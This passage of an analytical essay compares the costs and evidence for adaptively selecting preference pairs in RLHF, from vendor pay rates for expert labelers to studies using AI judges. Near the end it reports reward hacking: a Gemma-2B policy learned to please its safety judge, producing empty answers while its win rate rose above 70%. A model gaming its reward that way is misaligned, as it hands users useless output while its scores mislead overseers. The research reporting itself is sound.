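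Meta also used the batches to measure progress, and selecting pairs would have interfered with that. Labelers compared the responses of each new version of the model with those of the previous version, which Scialom said gave the team an automatic win rate at each update. Keeping only pairs that the reward model scored as close would have moved the win rate toward 50%, even if the new version were much better. But Meta needed only some random pairs for this measurement. With 10,000 of them, the win rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, and the last batch was 25 times that size.

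With weekly delivery, a company therefore can't choose each comparison based on the previous answer, but it can use this week's reward model to choose next week's pairs. Neither Meta's paper nor Scialom explains why Meta didn't try this. Scialom recalls that the team had to work out the basics in a very short time, including how many labels to buy and how often to retrain, because other companies hadn't published the details. A team in that position might well leave out a selection rule, though this is only a guess.

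### Expert pay and the move to rubrics

By late 2026, vendors were recruiting many more professionals. The hourly rates in the table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The other columns show what a comparison would cost at those rates, excluding the vendor's charge.

| Expert | Advertised hourly rate | 5-minute comparison | 30-minute comparison |
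|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | $10 | $60 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $14 | $85 |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | $33 | $200 |

Many advertisements offer far less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates from the vendors' job boards. On December 4, 2026, the vendors' median rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

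Contractors may also earn much less than the advertised rates suggest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the vendor Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, which is an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science. Many must therefore work short days or earn much less than $90 an hour.

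Much of this work no longer consists of comparisons. A contractor whom the Chinese news site 凤凰网 calls Katya, a pseudonym, joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote prompts and ideal answers. For each prompt they also wrote a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that a good answer must meet. Each task took hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write criteria for work that has no such test.

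Katya's project paused after two days, and a manager canceled it a few days later. Mercor then offered Katya another job, evaluating chatbot conversations, and the introductory call came 45 minutes after Katya signed the contract. This suggests that vendors can move people between projects much faster than Lambert's account implies, at least for general work. Companies may be able to change their mix of subjects more easily than it seems, though this flexibility makes workers' income unpredictable.

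With rubrics, the company no longer has to choose which pairs of responses people should judge. A model can use the same rubric to grade any number of answers, including answers from later policies. The same is true of a training environment, a simulated setting in which a model attempts a task and receives an automatic score. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert says such environments have made the data industry far more complex.

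A company can still choose which tasks an expert spends time on. It could have its current model answer a draft prompt several times and ask the expert to read the answers before writing a rubric. If the answers are all excellent or all complete failures, training on that prompt will teach the model little, because reinforcement learning needs some answers to score higher than others. Ten minutes of reading could therefore save three hours of writing, without the need for an ensemble.

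### Whether dearer labels favor selection

Higher pay raises the cost of both wasted labels and idle time. In the earlier break-even example, selection had to save 32% of the labels to cover the cost of ten extra rounds and the idle time they caused. If labels cost $50 instead of $5, and labelers were idle for just as long, the threshold would fall because computing and engineering would be a smaller share of the budget. But it would fall only to about 21%, because the idle time would cost ten times as much.

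A company that already works in weekly batches avoids both costs, so choosing which pairs to label could pay for itself even at $5 a label. The company still needs a rule that finds better pairs than random sampling does. High label prices make such a rule more profitable, but the low price of ordinary labels was never much of an obstacle.

Expert labels could make such a rule harder to build, because companies can afford fewer of them. A budget of $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons at $5 each but only 2,500 at $200. Spread over ten fields of law, that is 250 per field, which is little evidence of where a reward model's predictions are wrong. But lawyers may disagree less about a point of law than ordinary labelers do about tone. If so, more of the reward model's uncertainty would be epistemic, and a label would be more likely to reduce it.

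## 2023 to 2026: Adaptive selection is tried again with AI judges

While vendors were recruiting lawyers and physicists, many researchers replaced paid human annotators with AI judges. An AI judge doesn't have to be scheduled or trained, and it labels a pair in seconds. This made adaptive selection much easier to test, because a team could select a few dozen pairs, label them, retrain and select again all day. But AI labels are also so cheap that a team gains little by needing fewer of them.

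### Labels at a fifth of a cent

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, released in March 2026 by Melikidze and colleagues, used the open model Qwen 3 235B as its judge. The judge rated each response on four qualities and processed about 12,000 pairs an hour. Matching that rate would take 1,000 people, each spending five minutes per pair. If the judge ran on the eight GPUs the team used for its experiments, at $3 an hour each, a comparison cost about 0.2 cents.

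The earlier break-even example gives a very different result at that price. In that example, a company bought 40,000 labels instead of 50,000 by scoring 16 candidates for each label it bought.

| | Labeler, $5 per comparison | AI judge, 0.2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 10,000 saved labels | $50,000 | $20 |
| Cost of scoring the candidates | $1,280 | $1,280 |

Labels would have to cost about 13 cents each before the saving covered the scoring, even with no extra rounds.

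AI judges cost more a few years ago. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and complained that it was expensive and slow. They tried the cheaper GPT-3.5, but when they asked it twice about the same 50 pairs, it gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time, so they paid for it and tested their models less often.

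### The first new rules

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes an early active version of DPO, which selects pairs in batches because large models are hard to update often. The rule that later studies tested most directly is the one from Muldrew and colleagues. It has two steps:

1. Estimate how varied the policy's responses to each prompt are, and keep the prompts with the most variation (the highest entropy).
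2. Have the policy write two responses to each of those prompts, and label the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's implied scores.

The second step selects pairs with large gaps instead of near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly, because DPO makes its largest corrections on them. At a gap of 3, the correction has a weight of 0.95 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranks it correctly. A near-tie always has a weight of about 0.5. Large-gap pairs therefore get larger corrections on average only if the policy ranks more than half of them wrongly, which is worse than guessing. If the rule works, there is probably another reason too, such as clearer labels on responses that differ more.

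They tested it on two language models with about 800 million parameters, with nine runs per setting. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results.

| Task | Labels | Random | Large gaps only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

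The percentages are win rates, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit. Muldrew and colleagues didn't report a saving in labels, but in the table, the two-step rule did about as well on reviews with 512 labels as random selection did with 768, a saving of about a third. These are very small numbers of labels, though, and the rule's lead on reviews was already shrinking by 768.

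Dwaracherla and colleagues proposed a different rule the same year, using double Thompson sampling. It draws two plausible versions of the reward model from an epistemic neural network and pairs the response that the first version scores highest with the response that the second scores highest. Both responses in a pair are therefore likely to be good.

Also in 2024, Melo and colleagues returned to recorded human labels. Besides the 33% saving on Reddit summaries, they report a 68% saving on news summaries, a type of text they hadn't trained the reward model on. The Reddit saving stayed between 31% and 33% when much larger language models produced the features.

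Part of this saving may come from the dataset. Its 92,858 comparisons cover only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so random draws often pick a prompt that already has labels. Melo and colleagues' rule avoids this repetition by favoring new prompts. A company with a new prompt for every pair would have less repetition to avoid, so it would probably save less.

### Pairing a good response with a bad one

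Melikidze and colleagues made selection part of a complete system for building preference datasets. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The system then worked through the prompts 64 at a time:

1. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen reward model estimated a score for each of the 30 responses, and a range of plausible scores around it.
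2. A selection rule picked two of the responses.
3. The judge decided which of the two was better.
4. The team retrained the heads on the labels so far and moved on to the next 64 prompts.

The system therefore chose which responses to compare, but not which prompts to use. The team introduced two rules for step 2. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score from each response's range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB is deterministic and picks the pair whose scores would differ most if one response were at the top of its range and the other at the bottom of its own.

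Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are four responses:

| Response | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| D | −1.8 | −2.2 to −1.4 |

DeltaUCB requests a label for A and D, the pair whose order is least in doubt, and DRTS usually does too. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick A and B, the two most likely to be best. A rule that selects the most uncertain comparison picks B and C, since either could be well ahead of the other.

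The team trained two models on each finished dataset, a policy with DPO and a separate reward model. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The policy's gain is an average over four tests covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average score of preferred and rejected response, out of 5 | DPO policy, points gained | Reward model, points gained |
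|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 4.7 and 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 4.5 and 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.9 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 and 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

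With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. The paper bases its claim to need only a sixth of the labels on this result. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without adaptive selection.

The gain for reward models may not be real. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated both rules with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs in the table. The gains may have dropped partly because the team had tuned the adaptive rules separately for each use and kept the best settings, while random selection has no settings to tune.

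The DPO gains held up better, at 11.4 and 10.1 points. They also don't depend entirely on the chat test, where the differences were largest. Without that test, DRTS gained an average of 8.3 points in the main results, and random pairs gained 3.6.

Even so, little of the DPO gain seems to come from the judge's decisions. The method with the highest DPO score in the table uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. It did badly for reward models and with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, so it isn't a general replacement. But its DPO score suggests that DPO benefits mainly from pairing a strong answer with a weak one. Random pairs also did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO when there were enough of them.

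DRTS did substantially worse when only the 15 largest of the 30 models wrote the responses. Using the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30.

Saving labels this way requires generating more responses. For 10,000 prompts, 30 models generate 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000. If people label pairs at $5 each, the company would still save $250,000 on labels. With an AI judge, it would save about $100 and might well spend more than that on the extra responses. The ten-model version would need only 100,000 responses, so it could save on both labels and responses.

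AI judges also make it practical to label every response. At 12,000 pairs an hour, Qwen 3 235B could score all 30 responses to every prompt in about three days. The team scored them all in advance to make its experiments easier to run. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt gave results close to those of the new rules, without any uncertainty estimates.

### Random selection with a single policy

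In April 2026, Oh and colleagues published *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which tests a version of the two-step rule from Muldrew and colleagues on newer models. Four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters generated their own responses during DPO training. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The team compared the rule with random selection in 27 combinations of model, judge and task, and ran each three times.

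Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 cases. With judges from the GPT-5 family, it was ahead in all six, by 3 to 19 points. Three of those six cases involved training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions. Random selection gave that model win rates of 53% to 58%, but the selection rule gave it 49% to 52%, so training with the rule barely improved the model.

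Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, and that almost any sample of their own responses is informative enough. That could explain why random selection does as well as the rule, but not why it does better. It may do better because the rule concentrates on unusual prompts and responses, so the policy learns less about ordinary ones, but the study doesn't test this.

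The rule did have one apparent advantage. In some runs, the policy learned to please the judge and lost much of its general ability. On the harmlessness task, this happened to Gemma-2B with random selection:

| Judge | Change in accuracy on standard tests, random | Change, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −12.4 points | −0.4 |

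Each figure averages three runs, and the runs differed greatly, which is consistent with one disastrous run out of three. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the results, including with the selection rule. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either method when Skywork, a stronger reward model, was the judge. If each average drop of more than 9 points reflects one disastrous run, random selection had six and the rule had three, out of 81 runs each. That difference could easily be chance. A company worried about such collapses would probably do better to use a stronger judge and stop runs that go wrong.

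The rule was also slow. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Most of the extra time presumably went to generating and scoring responses that were never used.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no models above 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from only two datasets, with no code or long reasoning. The result therefore counts strongly against this particular rule and much less against rules that use an ensemble or select for variety.

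### Near-ties and high-variance prompts

Zhao and Jun, in February 2026, returned to near-ties. Their practical rule gives each pair a score:

score = uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

The selection rule scores a pair highest if its reward gap is poorly known and close to zero. This can provably save many labels in a simple case. Suppose a reward model has 100 independent features, and each available pair tests one of them. The gap is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last. A rule based only on uncertainty keeps collecting labels for all 100 pairs until the order of the hardest one is clear, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels, ignoring constant factors. The selection rule that also considers the size of the gap drops each easy pair once its order is clear, and needs on the order of 200.

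The gains were smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun replayed human labels from HH-RLHF in batches of 50, with a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with their rule predicted labelers' choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other rules. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models generally scored the picks made with Zhao and Jun's rule higher, but some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

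In 2025, Guo and colleagues selected prompts instead of pairs. They had a model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the half of the prompts with the highest variance in predicted preferences. In four tests, DPO on these prompts gave length-corrected win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than DPO on a random half. The reward model also chose the preferred responses, so the experiment didn't reduce the number of labels needed from people or a separate judge.

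They also report that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a better policy than training on the whole dataset, with a win rate of 34.3% against 32.5%. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. More importantly, they didn't train on a random 10% for comparison, so the gain could come from using less data, whichever prompts they kept.

In November 2026, Roy, Ren and Yu's *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* applied adaptive selection to the related problem of finding which of several models answers each kind of prompt best. Their method chooses which two models to compare and can work in batches. On three benchmark datasets, it found the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. This problem is easier than RLHF in one respect, because the method only has to learn about a short list of fixed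 models, not a policy that keeps changing.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of responses | Source of labels | What the rule favors | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Current policy | GPT-4 | Large predicted gaps | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
| Melo and colleagues | Stored summaries | People, recorded earlier | Uncertain pairs and new prompts | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
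| Guo and colleagues | One starting model | Reward model | Prompts with strong predicted preferences | Win rate 0.2 to 3.4 points higher |
| Zhao and Jun | Stored responses | People, recorded earlier | Uncertain near-ties | More accurate reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models | Qwen 3 235B | Large possible gaps | Much better DPO policy, similar reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | Large predicted gaps | No consistent gain |

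The two most directly opposed studies, by Melikidze and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, both used rules that favor large gaps. They probably differ most in their pools of responses. A pool with models of 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters contains very good and very bad answers to most prompts, and a rule can pair them. Two answers from one policy are usually much closer in quality, so large gaps are rare. The poor result with only the 15 largest models supports this explanation.

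A mixed pool isn't always necessary. Asghari and colleagues reported a large gain with a single policy, but they selected pairs by disagreement within an ensemble, so how a team estimates the gaps may matter too. Oh and colleagues estimated the gaps from the policy itself. Before DPO training begins, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every response has an implied score of zero and the rule ranks all pairs equally. Muldrew and colleagues likewise saw no clear benefit in their first batch of 128.

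Melikidze and colleagues started from a public reward model that was already good at ranking responses, so their rules had useful estimates from the first batch. But training that model took a large number of preference labels, which are not included in the claim of needing a sixth of the data. A company with a good reward model from an earlier project has already paid for such labels, while a company starting in a new field may have nothing comparable.

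Muldrew and colleagues also used far fewer labels, stopping at 768, while Oh and colleagues trained on datasets of 10,000 examples. Selection matters more when labels are few, and Muldrew and colleagues' older models probably had more to learn from each label.

Finally, a selection rule can work for DPO but not for a reward model. A DPO policy can learn what to write and what to avoid from a pair with an obvious winner, even if the label was predictable, but a reward model learns little about close calls from that pair. So Zhao and Jun can be right to look for near-ties even though Melikidze and colleagues get better policies by avoiding them. The companies in earlier sections mostly trained separate reward models, and the evidence that large-gap rules help reward models is weak.

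The studies also measure efficiency differently. Oh and colleagues report the time their rule took and conclude that it isn't worth using. Melikidze and colleagues say their method saves labels, not the computing needed to write responses. Counting labels better reflects the costs of a company that pays people to label. If 40 labelers take five minutes per pair, a cycle of 64 pairs takes about 10 minutes. Selection lengthens it to about 13 minutes, an increase of about 28%, whereas Oh and colleagues measured a 20-fold slowdown without human labelers.

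### What an AI judge leaves out

An AI judge is usually more consistent than a group of people, so selection may look better than it would with human labelers, as with the simulated teachers in robotics. The risk is greatest for rules that select near-ties. Rules that select pairs with large gaps should lose less of their advantage with human labelers, since people mostly agree about obvious cases.

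AI judges miss some flaws, which can mislead both selection and training. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B's answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. Meanwhile, its win rate according to the safety judge rose above 70%. A person would probably have complained about the blank answers within minutes. People miss flaws too, as OpenAI found in 2019 when its labelers rewarded copied sentences, but a rule that works around one kind of error may not work around the other.

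Simulation also leaves out how people react to the selected pairs. Labelers may slow down, guess more often or ask for higher pay when the pairs are difficult, and they may need new instructions for unfamiliar topics. AI judges don't have these problems. If selected pairs take labelers six minutes instead of five, a 20% saving in labels becomes a 4% saving in hours.

Zhao and Jun, like Melo and colleagues, replayed recorded human labels, which solves only part of this problem. The recorded disagreements are real, but people made those judgments while working through an ordinary mix of easy and hard pairs. Nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers in a batch of mostly hard pairs.

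During a normal contract, a company could test whether adaptively selected pairs take longer to label or cause more disagreement than random ones. It would select half of a week's pairs adaptively, draw the other half at random, and mix them so that labelers couldn't tell which were which. Because mixing would hide the effect of a batch made up entirely of selected pairs, the company would need to test such a batch separately.
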